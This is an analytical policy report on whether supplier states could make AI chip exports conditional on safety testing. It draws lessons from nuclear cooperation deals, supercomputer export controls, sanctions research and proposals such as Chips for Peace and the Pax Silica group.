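The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) lists what the association considers the agreement's main faults. The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol, an IAEA arrangement that gives inspectors wider access and helps them find undeclared facilities. Instead, it uses a bilateral arrangement that apparently covers only sites where the two countries work together. Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium up to 20 per cent, and two side letters remain secret. The association opposes the agreement, but its main factual points match those in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. AGSI adds that enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense.

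President Trump also said the deal would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The deal's text contains no such condition, and the Saudis have neither accepted nor openly disputed it, so they can't be sure what they have agreed to.

Congress received the agreement on 24 August. Opponents would have needed a two-thirds majority to override a veto. On 3 December, AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force later that month. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could still make it harder to carry out.

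Gheorghe had predicted much of this in 2019. She wrote that Saudi Arabia would set suppliers against each other, that China could offer easier terms, and that the United States would then probably hesitate to insist on the gold standard. The outcome fits her prediction, though the administration also wanted a closer relationship with Riyadh and the contracts, which are worth tens of billions of dollars. Lantis, who studied agreements of this kind, found that commercial competition shaped suppliers' offers at least as much as strategic aims did. The comparison suggests that Gulf buyers of chips could quickly become less willing to accept safety terms once China can sell comparable chips, even if they would still prefer American ones.

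### Supercomputers

Supercomputers in the 1980s could forecast the weather or help design nuclear weapons. Cray Research and a few other American companies made most of them, and Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC in Japan made nearly all the rest. That decade, the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their exports and ask buyers for similar safeguards, so that a company could not win an order by offering looser ones. They revised the arrangement in 1991.

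The two states that made supercomputers needed their own agreement because CoCom, the Western allies' export-control committee, covered a different set of buyers. CoCom's members, which included Japan and most of NATO, agreed on what to keep from the Soviet bloc and China, and any member could veto an exception. CoCom did not control sales to India, Israel or Brazil because they were not communist countries. For those buyers, an agreement between the two states was enough.

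A supercomputer's buyer could use it only for approved purposes and had to guard it around the clock, control the passwords and keep detailed logs of its use. Security staff could inspect a program before it ran and stop it. American rules also provided for the seller's staff to be on site or readily available. These safeguards came closer than any present chip rule to supervising what a buyer computes.

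India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The United States refused to sell the model India asked for, but in 1987 it approved a smaller one, the X-MP/14, for weather research under a security plan. India accepted and seems to have kept to the terms. Japan did not make a better offer. The United States also refused a Cray to a science institute in Bangalore. These refusals helped persuade India to set up its own supercomputer programme in 1988, which produced a parallel computer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

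Faster ordinary processors then undermined the controls. The 1991 arrangement covered machines above 195 million theoretical operations a second. By 1996 the United States was letting civilian customers in countries such as India, China and Russia buy machines of up to 7,000 million operations a second without a licence, because buyers could reach the old limit with common equipment. Some cheating followed. An American computer sold for civilian use in Beijing turned up at a military institute in Changsha, and the United States had it returned in 1997. Russian nuclear-weapons laboratories also obtained American machines without the licences they needed.

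Congress responded by requiring officials to visit every computer above a certain speed after its delivery to those countries. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, pointed out in 1998 that a visit could show where a computer was but not how its owner was using it. In 2004 it reported that officials checked only a small share of sensitive exports of all kinds after shipment, often did not ask whether the buyer was meeting the licence conditions, and in many cases lacked the technical training to judge. Some buyers didn't know their licences had conditions. These findings suggest that officials would struggle to enforce a condition about model testing, which is harder to check than anything in a supercomputer security plan.

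CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more members, including Russia, but none can veto another member's sale.

### Where AI chips differ

Nuclear suppliers could withhold enrichment and reprocessing plants and still sell reactors, because a country with reactors alone cannot make a bomb. AI chips cannot be separated this way, because the same 30,000 chips could train a weather model, a customer-service chatbot or a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A supplier that wants to allow only some of these uses has to set conditions on how the chips are used. The supercomputer plans set conditions of this kind, and the auditors found them the hardest to check.

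Chips are also far more numerous than nuclear facilities. Gheorghe's list of the world's research reactors, power reactors, and enrichment and reprocessing plants has about 1,700 entries. Tarn wants 30,000 chips for one data centre, and Nvidia makes millions a year. An inspectorate could visit large data centres, because there are far fewer of them, but it could not inspect each chip as the IAEA inspects a reactor.

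A power reactor runs for decades and needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a fuel cut-off soon affects a plant the buyer already has. Installed chips keep working without resupply, so a cut-off mainly affects the next data centre. On the other hand, India could change fuel suppliers and keep the same reactors, while an AI developer has to keep replacing its chips.

A developer can train a model in a foreign data centre and download the weights, whereas plutonium made in a foreign reactor has to be physically moved. Guards and password rules could control access to a single Cray supercomputer in New Delhi. For chips, a condition as broad as full-scope safeguards would have to cover all the computing power a developer owns or rents, including in the supplier's own country.

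## What do studies of trade-linked agreements and sanctions find?

Linking trade to another promise seems to help governments reach agreements, but researchers disagree about how much it changes what governments do after signing. In research on sanctions, backing from an international organisation predicts success better than the number of countries taking part. None of this research concerns a promise as hard to check as a developer's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities.

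### Trade offers in alliance talks

Studies of whether linkage helps governments agree must count the talks that failed as well as those that produced a treaty. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected records of failed European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 and combined them with a database of alliance treaties. He compared talks in which a government offered trade concessions with similar talks in which nobody did. According to his doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, offering to add an economic part to the talks raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points.

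The effect is large, but governments did not make these offers at random. A government that badly wanted an ally, or thought a deal was close, may have been more willing to offer trade and might have succeeded without it. Poast used matching, which compares cases that are alike in measurable ways, but a government's private eagerness is hard to measure. His result also concerns offers of something new, so it is weak evidence about threats to take away what a buyer already has.

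*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) tests whether linkage also helps governments keep agreements by looking at buffer states, which lie between two countries that have recently been at war. Rivals often invade such states, so an ally has good reason to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those in other alliances, and their allies took advantage of them less often. Poast reasons that if linkage works here, it should work in easier cases. But an ally that already cared about a buffer state may have been more willing both to trade with it and to defend it.

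According to ISSF, Poast found in a later book that alliance talks usually fail when the parties have incompatible war plans, especially if they also have attractive alternatives. A chip buyer with other suppliers is in a similar position to a government with other possible allies.

### Human-rights clauses in trade agreements

Many trade agreements mention human rights, but only some allow one side to withdraw trade benefits if the other violates them. Hafner-Burton (2005), in *Trading Human Rights*, calls the enforceable clauses hard and the others soft. She used Amnesty International's annual reports to score 176 governments on a five-point scale of repression, and compared those in agreements with hard clauses, soft clauses or neither.

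Governments with a hard clause tended to become less repressive the next year than otherwise similar governments. Ratifying human-rights treaties, which have no trade penalty, made no measurable difference. The effect of a hard clause was modest. For a government one step from the worst level of repression, it raised the chance of improvement within a year from roughly 44 per cent to roughly 50 per cent.

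Her main estimate doesn't clearly show that enforceability made the difference. Hard and soft clauses had almost the same estimated effect on repression (−0.255 and −0.265, where negative means less repression). Fewer states had soft clauses, so their estimate was less certain and could be due to chance. Hard clauses did somewhat better than soft ones on her two alternative measures of repression.

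Her case studies give more direct evidence that enforcement can work. After the 1994 genocide, the European Community promised Rwanda's new government 22 million ecu (the euro's forerunner) for reconstruction if it respected basic rights. When Rwandan soldiers massacred people at a refugee camp, the Community withheld the money until the government agreed in 1995 to prosecute those responsible. France, however, continued to give Rwanda its own aid. In Pakistan's case, the European Commission threatened to ban imports made with child labour and also offered incentives. Pakistan passed a law against child labour, so the Commission never imposed the ban.

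Hafner-Burton thinks trade pressure works best on countries that want to join the European Union. The EU held back membership talks with Slovakia until its government treated minorities and the political opposition better. Like Slovakia before it joined, a chip buyer is easiest to influence when it has a lot to gain and has not yet received it. But Zimbabwe went without trade benefits rather than reform, and those offering benefits to China and Russia lacked the will to enforce their conditions.

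This evidence comes mainly from Europe. Of the states with a hard clause, 88 per cent had a trade agreement with the EU, and Hafner-Burton found no strong case evidence from agreements that did not involve Europe or the United States.

### Would they have behaved well anyway?

Governments comply with most of the treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that this may be because most of those treaties require little more than the governments would have done anyway. A high compliance rate is therefore poor evidence that a treaty is effective.

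Suppose a supplier offers chips on condition of safety testing to 100 developers, 60 of which would have tested their models anyway. Of those 60, 55 sign. Of the other 40, 10 sign, and 5 of those 10 start testing because of the condition.Altogether, 60 of the 65 signatories test (92 per cent), compared with 5 of the 35 developers that did not sign (14 per cent). The condition changed the behaviour of only 5 developers, a much smaller effect than the difference between those rates suggests.

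Spilker and Böhmelt (2012) argue in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited* that Hafner-Burton's result has this problem. A government that expects to violate human rights has good reason to refuse an enforceable clause, and its partner has little reason to insist on one that would later force it to choose between losing trade and looking weak. Enforceable clauses should therefore appear mostly in agreements where neither side expects violations.

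One study used data on 249 trade agreements and 174 countries from 1977 to 2009. Its first analysis, like Hafner-Burton's, linked hard human-rights clauses with less repression. The study then matched each country that had a hard clause in a given year with a case that had none but was similar in trade, democracy and ratification of human-rights treaties. After this matching, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero in any of four versions of the analysis.

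This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't show that hard clauses have no effect. The matched estimates are imprecise, and in three of the four versions the usual margin of error includes an effect as large as Hafner-Burton's. The matching may also hide improvements that a government makes to get an agreement. If Slovakia had become more democratic to qualify, pairing it with an equally democratic country would have left that improvement out of the estimate.

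The two studies may also disagree about which clauses are hard. Spilker and Böhmelt cite the EU's agreement with Egypt as one that does not mention human rights, while Hafner-Burton cites the EU's Mediterranean agreements, which include Egypt's, as examples of agreements with hard clauses. But when Spilker and Böhmelt repeated her original analysis with their own data, soft clauses were associated with slightly more repression, which supports her distinction between hard and soft clauses.

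A chip supplier could better measure the effect of its conditions if it knew what each buyer did beforehand. It could compare how much testing Tarn did on its previous model with how much Tarn did under the licence. It would also need to know how much testing similar developers without a licence condition were doing, since testing might have increased everywhere.

### Trade limits in environmental treaties

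The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosols. Members had to stop buying these chemicals from non-members and, later, stop selling the chemicals to them. They also had to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals. A country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

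In a 1997 article, the economist Scott Barrett used a simple model to explain how the threat of trade sanctions can bring every country into an environmental agreement. Countries that restrict pollution may lose production to those that don't. A ban on trade with outsiders removes this advantage, but members lose trade too. If only a few countries have joined, they may lose more by imposing the ban than by tolerating the outsiders, so nobody believes the threat. Once enough have joined, the ban is worth imposing and the remaining countries do better by joining. A treaty can therefore help by applying its trade limits only after a minimum number of countries have joined.

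Countries had other reasons to join besides the trade limits. Rich countries stood to gain so much from protecting the ozone layer that some had reason to cut CFCs even if others didn't. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. China and India joined only after that. The treaty's success is evidence that penalties, payments and available substitutes can work in combination, but we can't tell from it how much the penalties achieved by themselves.

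The Montreal Protocol's members considered restricting trade in products made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided this was impractical. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but can't tell by looking at a circuit board whether the factory cleaned it with them. A promise about safety testing is similarly hard to check, because a finished AI model doesn't reveal how carefully its developer tested it.

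In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus published simulations of a "climate club", whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and let each decide whether to join. No club was stable without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough for every region to join. At $50, nearly full membership required a tariff of about 5 per cent. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff, the highest he tried, was too low to achieve nearly full membership.

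This supports the theoretical result that linkage works better for modest demands than for drastic ones. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and that members would charge the carbon price they had promised. His simulations are therefore about whether countries join, and they would be too optimistic if applied to a buyer like China, which can retaliate, or to a promise that members can secretly break.

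### What one state achieved with import bans

The United States has often threatened to block imports from countries that do not follow its rules on fishing and wildlife. In *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found that such pressure was most likely when environmental groups and an American industry wanted the same thing. For example, US law required American shrimp fishers to use nets from which sea turtles could escape, so they wanted their foreign competitors to bear the same cost. The American fishers would also sell more shrimp if a country refused and lost access to the US market, so they had good reason to press Washington to carry out its threat, and foreign governments could see this.

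The incentives are different for chips, because Nvidia would oppose losing Tarn as a customer. Alder might be pleased to see its competitor lose its chips, but it would also worry about facing the same testing. DeSombre's cases are therefore evidence that one state can change foreign conduct through trade when conditions make its threats unusually believable.

The shrimp dispute also set a legal precedent. In 1998 the WTO's appeal body ruled against the United States, partly because the Americans had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. They then made a serious effort to negotiate with the rest and gave them more freedom over how to protect turtles, and in 2001 the appeal body accepted the revised ban. A state defending a safety condition on chips would likewise have a better case if it had first sought an agreement and treated buyers alike.

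The United States also makes lower tariffs for developing countries depend on workers' rights, and has enforced this condition unevenly. Hafner-Burton notes that officials have routinely dismissed or delayed petitions against particular countries. Mauritania's government created an office to deal with slavery, and in 1999 President Clinton announced that he intended to grant the country trade preferences. ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* points out that Mauritania had also recognised Israel and broken off relations with Iraq. The United States could therefore have been rewarding these diplomatic moves as much as the action on slavery.

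Côte d'Ivoire got access to a separate American scheme for African exporters after taking modest steps against child labour on cocoa farms, while serious violations of civil rights continued. The lower tariffs affected about $50 million of its exports in 2002. The United States got some of what it asked for in both countries, but other governments could conclude that friendly relations with it might help them as much as compliance. Chip buyers could reach the same conclusion from the licences granted in the Gulf.

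### Why early studies favoured sanctions by one state

Early research on sanctions found that they worked no better, and sometimes worse, when more countries joined. Most of this research used cases collected by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, counted at least four studies in which the successful cases had the least cooperation. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999), in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions*, noted that sanctions by several countries do more economic damage but often achieve less politically.

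The data recorded real differences in cooperation. Drezner compared 110 cases with trade statistics. Where one country acted alone, its sanctions affected 18 per cent of the target's trade on average. In the ten cases with the most cooperation, the sanctioning countries together accounted for 56 per cent.

One possible explanation is that members drop out once sanctions have begun, and Drezner's evidence pointed to this. A target that expects members to drop out can wait for the coalition to break up. Another possible explanation is that countries seek help mainly in the hardest disputes. Drezner found no sign of this, since cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile countries.

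After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States placed an embargo on grain sales to it. In 1980 Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina promised not to take advantage of the embargo. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina began to sell. Australia and then Canada followed. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year, and President Reagan ended the embargo in 1981.

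Drezner concluded that a loose coalition does worse than one determined state, while a coalition backed by an international organisation does better. An organisation can compensate members that lose trade, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. It also lets governments check that others are still taking part and helps them resist pressure from domestic companies that want to sell. A government that drops out damages the organisation as well as the sanctions, so it has more to lose.

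Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) explains how the leading state gets others to join sanctions. It usually has to offer them money or concessions, and accepting losses itself helps convince them that it is serious. Working through an international organisation makes this easier because the members have other business with each other. During the Falklands war of 1982, for example, Britain kept most of the European Community behind sanctions on Argentina partly by linking the sanctions to a dispute over the Community's budget. Linking issues can therefore keep suppliers in a coalition as well as put pressure on the buyer.

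Miers and Morgan (2002) proposed a different explanation, based on the number of demands. If several countries want several things, the target can offer a deal that satisfies some of the countries and isolates the rest. It can't divide them as easily if they all want one thing. Suppose one chip supplier cares most about diversion and another about model testing. Tarn could offer perfect customer records and no testing, and the supplier that cared about diversion might accept. Such a deal is harder to make when the suppliers act through an organisation with an agreed list of demands.

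Only 24 of the sanctions Drezner studied had an organisation's support, so his conclusion rests on few cases. Organisations may also tend to support sanctions that already have wide backing, and that backing could explain part of the success. His study counted only sanctions that governments had imposed, as did the studies he was trying to explain.

### What changed with newer data

As Miller argued about nuclear programmes, counting only imposed sanctions misses the threats that worked. This omission can also distort comparisons between sanctions by one country and sanctions by several. If a second chip-supplying country joined the first, more companies might give in before sanctions were imposed. The sanctions that were imposed could then look less successful, because only the most determined companies would still face them.

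A newer database, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), covers 888 cases between 1971 and 2000 and includes threatened sanctions as well as imposed ones. Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, used it to repeat the comparison and found that sanctions by several countries worked more often than sanctions by one. The advantage depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an international institution was involved, as Miers and Morgan had argued.

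Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, then checked how much such results depend on which other factors a researcher includes. They tested all 262,143 possible combinations of 18 factors that earlier studies had considered important. Their data covered 842 cases, and in 332 of them, about two-fifths, nobody imposed sanctions. A study of imposed sanctions alone would have missed those cases, though some were threats that the sender dropped.

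High costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution predicted success in every combination, for both threats and imposed sanctions. The number of countries taking part had no consistent effect once the researchers accounted for the other factors. This fits Drezner's view, based on older data, that organisation matters more than the number of countries.

Two other results also bear on chip licences, but they are less reliable than the two main ones because they depended on which other factors the researchers included. Threats worked more often when the sender also offered a reward, and less often when the threat covered several issues. If the same is true for chips, adding safety testing to a threat about diversion could make the threat less effective, while offering a larger chip allowance in return for testing could help.

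Institutions may become involved in disputes that are easier to win, and none of the 18 factors directly measures how easy a dispute is. Running many models wouldn't remove this bias, because all of them would share it. Bapat and colleagues also counted negotiated settlements as successes. By that measure, a case in which a supplier demanded four months of testing and the developer agreed to one could count as a success.

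The change in results may also have to do with the period. Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, published an updated count from Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's data. Subtracting the cases in which the United States acted alone from all American cases gives the following success rates:

| American sanctions | 1914–1969 | 1970–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 10 of 19 (53%) | 11 of 54 (20%) |
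| With other countries | 7 of 17 (41%) | 25 of 57 (44%) |

Acting alone worked slightly better than acting together before 1970 and much worse afterwards. The early studies included the older period, but TIES begins in 1971, so researchers using the two data sets might have disagreed even if both had counted threats. There are few earlier cases, and the goals of sanctions may also have changed. Still, the decline in the success of acting alone makes sense if countries found it easier to replace American trade as other economies grew.

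The United States has a much larger share of the world's advanced chips than of world trade, so its position in chips today may be closer to its general economic position before 1970. If so, the recent average of 20 per cent is too pessimistic for a threat against a developer like Tarn. The more recent record will become a better guide as Chinese or other chips become available.

In the same count, governments succeeded more often when they sought a modest change of policy (23 of 46 cases, or 50 per cent) than when they had other goals, such as changing a regime or stopping a military campaign (53 of 178, or 30 per cent). The New York Times (2022) reports that, in newer data, sanctioning countries fully achieved about 35 per cent of their goals. The economists who gave this estimate, Yotov and Syropoulos, warned that judging success involves some interpretation. The estimate also leaves out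 threats, and including them would probably raise the rate.

### What carries over to chips

Targets gave in more often when refusing was costly, when the sender offered something in return and when the demand was modest. All three findings should apply to chip buyers. They also fit linkage theory, which favours asking for modest commitments in return for chips a buyer doesn't yet have.

The grain embargo is a less direct guide. Several countries could sell the Soviet Union the same grain within weeks, but no other country can quickly replace an order for 30,000 advanced chips. Loose cooperation among chip suppliers might therefore last longer than it did among grain exporters. A supplier would still be tempted to sell, as grain exporters were, if it made something the others had agreed to withhold.

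Most of the studies are about governments, but the promise to test would come from a company. Tarn has no territory to defend or election to win, so it may accept terms that its government would reject as foreign interference. Its government could also stop it from accepting them, as China did with the H200. Studies of how governments respond to sanctions are probably a better guide to whether the government would step in than to whether Tarn would accept.

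The cases studied differ most from AI safety commitments in what outsiders can see. Amnesty International can document killings and detentions, customs officers can find CFCs, and anyone can see when an ally fails to send troops, but careless safety testing may leave no visible sign. The studies therefore give more reason to expect that linkage could persuade a developer to sign, or to do something visible such as admitting inspectors, than that it would make the developer test carefully when nobody can check.

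## How would several supplier states attach safety conditions together?

No group of states has yet made chip sales depend on safety commitments, but researchers have made three proposals for how one might. In each, states would regulate their own AI developers and refuse advanced chips to states that don't. The proposals give much less detail on how a state that has been cut off would regain its supply, and only one includes a penalty that would clearly hurt a state that makes its own chips. The United States has assembled a group called Pax Silica, which contains most of the states such a scheme would need. Its founding declaration does not mention testing models, and its later statement on AI favours light regulation.

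### Three proposals

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a bargain among the United States, its democratic allies and any other state willing to accept the terms. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with states that would otherwise get few of them, and deny non-members high-risk models and the chips needed to make them. Members would negotiate safety standards, an intergovernmental organisation would publish them, and each member would write them into its own law. The standards would cover only catastrophic risks. If tests showed that a model had no seriously dangerous abilities, each country would decide for itself how to treat it.

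Under O'Keefe's proposal, the organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would also assess one another. Powerful members would contribute their own intelligence and apply diplomatic pressure. A state that did not comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe does not describe how an expelled state could rejoin.

A year earlier, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave them to regulate companies. To earn a certificate, a state might have to license large training runs, the firms that carry them out and the data centres they use. The suggested thresholds were 10²⁴ operations for a training run and 1,000 chips for a data centre. At the speed assumed earlier, Tarn's 30,000 chips would pass the training-run threshold in about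 a day, so regulators would now have to raise it to cover only frontier models.

Certified states would ban exports of AI chips to uncertified states and imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. In the stronger version of the plan, a state would have to put both bans into its own law before it could get a certificate, so a state that kept selling chips to an uncertified buyer could lose its certificate. A supplier could still refuse to sell chips to a certified state for other reasons.

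*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a plan modelled on the nuclear treaties. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether states and companies followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the parties would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that had not been found compliant. They could reassess a state that later met the standard.

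Belfield would build the agreement in four phases. Suppliers would give each chip an identity and record it in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. They would then add random audits, and later hardware features such as location checks. They would withhold chips from states outside the safety regime only in the fourth phase. The first three phases consist mostly of security conditions, and governments could complete them without asking anyone to test a model.

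| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What stops the chips | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Member states, through a central organisation | The organisation's inspectors, other members, national intelligence | Expulsion, or never joining | Not described |
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | The organisation, with national regulators and firms | The organisation checks states; states check firms | No certificate | Help with repairs, on the model of aviation |
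| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The international agency | The agency, with remote monitoring and perhaps inspections | No finding of compliance | Reassessment once the state complies |

### Do the suppliers bind themselves?

All three proposals would have supplier states accept the same rules they apply to buyers, so each would be a reciprocal agreement even if a few suppliers start it. Tarn's American competitor, Alder, would also have to test its models.

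The penalties are less even. Tarn would lose its chips if the United States expelled Tarn's country, but American companies could still buy from Nvidia if the other members expelled the United States. The import ban in the certification plan deals with this better, because Alder would lose foreign customers if the United States lost its certificate. That loss would matter to any developer that sells abroad.

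The allies could also withhold what American chip designers need from them, such as Taiwanese manufacturing and Dutch chipmaking machines. Belfield discusses this kind of leverage in a different case, where Washington tries to shut its allies out of a joint AI project. He doubts that the East Asian allies could use it, since they rely on the United States for their defence, and the same doubt applies to using it to punish an American breach.

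Another gap is military projects, which Trager and colleagues leave out because they expect arms control to progress more slowly. O'Keefe warns that states may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than private ones, and may be lenient with companies they consider important to national security. A supplier could therefore formally keep its promises while its defence ministry trained the riskiest models.

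Other drafts go further. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the states that make advanced chips, including China, agree on limits on computing and write them into national law, and chips report their use directly to an international agency. Those reports would give Tarn's government evidence about Alder that did not come from American regulators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also restrict some research, such as work on consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently, if that work would make violations harder to detect. Each state would be responsible for stopping any part of a banned project that took place on its territory.

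### From certificate to suspension

Suppose Tarn is based in Merrow, an invented state that makes no advanced chips and wants a certificate. The dates here are also invented, because none of the proposals includes a timetable.

Merrow passes a law that requires licences for large training runs and big data centres. Its regulator has only four engineers, so it asks the international organisation to monitor Tarn on its behalf. Trager and colleagues designed this service for small and poor states. The organisation does the technical work, but Merrow keeps the power to fine Tarn or stop a release. After a review, Merrow gets its certificate and Tarn's supplier can apply to ship the chips.

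Two years later, Tarn releases a model after skipping half the promised tests, and an employee reports it. At this point Tarn has broken Merrow's law, but Merrow may not have broken the agreement. If the regulator fines Tarn and makes it withdraw the model until the tests are done, the certificate should stand. If ministers instead protect Tarn because it is the country's only frontier developer, Merrow has broken the agreement.

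The organisation opens a review and gives Merrow ninety days to act. It could put Merrow on a public warning list in the meantime. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, keeps similar "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls. The suppliers might pause new orders above 1,000 chips and let smaller ones through.

Merrow does nothing, and the organisation suspends Merrow's certificate. Suppliers stop licensing large orders to every company in the country, including a hospital group that wants chips to read scans. Under the one-state design, BIS can revoke Tarn's licence without affecting the hospital group. A national suspension gives Merrow's other companies a reason to press their government to act against Tarn. It also punishes people who did nothing wrong, which could make the suppliers reluctant to enforce it.

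To get its certificate back, Merrow makes Tarn withdraw the model and finish the tests, and gives its own regulator more independence. The organisation may help, as the international aviation body did after a 2016 audit found safety problems in Kyrgyzstan's aviation. That body and experts from four countries trained officials there until the problems were resolved.

However, suspension is a weaker deterrent if the suspended country can regain access to chips. In the running example, Tarn gains 8 by breaking both its promises, and the earlier calculations assumed that it would then lose its chips for good. If both sides have safety obligations and Tarn could replace a fifth of the lost chips elsewhere, it would lose 2.6 a year. With δ at 0.8, the present value of its losses would be 7.7 for a six-year suspension and 8.2 for a seven-year one. Only the seven-year suspension would deter Tarn,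 and few governments would keep a friendly country suspended for that long.

The suppliers could instead make Tarn give up some of what it gained. If withdrawing the model wiped out half the gain from skipping the tests, breaking both promises would be worth 5 to Tarn, and three years of suspension would be enough. So it matters a good deal that Merrow must undo the breach, not just promise to do better, before it gets chips again.

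### What a second supplier adds

Suppose two states make comparable chips and only the first attaches conditions. If the first cuts Tarn off, Tarn can replace 60 per cent of its lost chips, mostly from the second, so *s* is 0.6. When both Tarn and the supplier have safety obligations, Tarn's total loss is 12 − 8*s*, or 7.2. That is less than the 8 it gains by cheating, so it cheats. If the second supplier joins and *s* falls to 0.2, the loss rises to 10.4 and Tarn keeps its promises.

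Mutual obligations are still necessary. If only Tarn makes safety promises, its loss is 3.2 with one supplier and 6.4 with two, and neither is enough. When both suppliers take part, they must also have at least a 77 per cent chance of discovering the breach in time.

Tarn may also think there is some chance, *u*, that the second supplier will sell to it despite a breach. If the suppliers are certain to discover a breach, Tarn's expected loss is 10.4 − 3.2*u*, and Tarn keeps its promises as long as *u* is no higher than 0.75. If they have a 90 per cent chance of discovering it, that limit falls to about 0.47. An unreliable partner can therefore be better than none, but only if inspections are likely to discover a breach.

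The partner may want a weaker standard. With one supplier, Tarn loses 7.2 if it cheats and gains 2 from breaking the chip promise, so the supplier can enforce a testing requirement that Tarn would gain up to 5.2 by skipping. With two suppliers, that limit rises to 8.4. If they compromise on a requirement above 5.2, they get more testing than the first supplier could have enforced alone.

No second supplier of this kind exists today. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan all contribute to the same Nvidia-designed chips, so Tarn cannot turn from one to another. For now, their cooperation mainly helps to delay the emergence of a rival supplier. The numbers apply to a later market, in which China or some other country sells good chips in large quantities.

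### What the allies do now

The controls on chips for China began as an American policy that allies later joined. Belfield attributes the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to shared worry about China and to the value they place on their alliance with the United States. Neither reason is much help in predicting whether these states would refuse chips to a careless developer in a friendly country.

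Allied export law was not designed to attach safety conditions to chip exports. Most allies base their control lists on four international arrangements, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) notes that Russia belongs to three of the four. Wassenaar adds items by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new ones. Japan and the Netherlands therefore restricted exports of chipmaking equipment under national rules in 2023.

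A safety condition would probably need the same route. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. A Dutch minister could argue that a model able to help with pathogens threatens public security. But this would be a new use of the rule, and each ally would need its own legal basis for the condition. The resulting rules might differ enough for a buyer to look for the easiest one.

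Governments that join the existing controls would also have to share records and inspectors to check how buyers use chips after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no means of verifying this, so adding more governments would not on its own make buyers easier to check.

O'Keefe suggests turning the present coordination into something like CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee. He wants procedures that restrain the more powerful members from acting alone. The United States has shown little interest in such restraint.

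### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026), including the Netherlands and some large buyers of chips, such as India and the United Arab Emirates (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU as a whole (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan supports the principles through a separate statement but is not a formal signatory (Start Magazine, *All about Pax Silica*).

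So the group has nearly all the suppliers that a joint safety condition would need. Its declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full, is about secure supply chains, investment and unfair trade. In the passage closest to export control, the signatories say they "understand the importance" of coordinating enforcement to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration mentions "trustworthy systems" without defining them, and it contains no request for governments to regulate their developers.

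At the group's second summit, in June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that it commits them to "pro-innovation" regulation and wider access to computing power. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a choice of pro-growth policies over strict rules. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told the summit that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". A government that wanted to add a testing requirement would have to reverse the statement's approach to regulation as well as add a clause.

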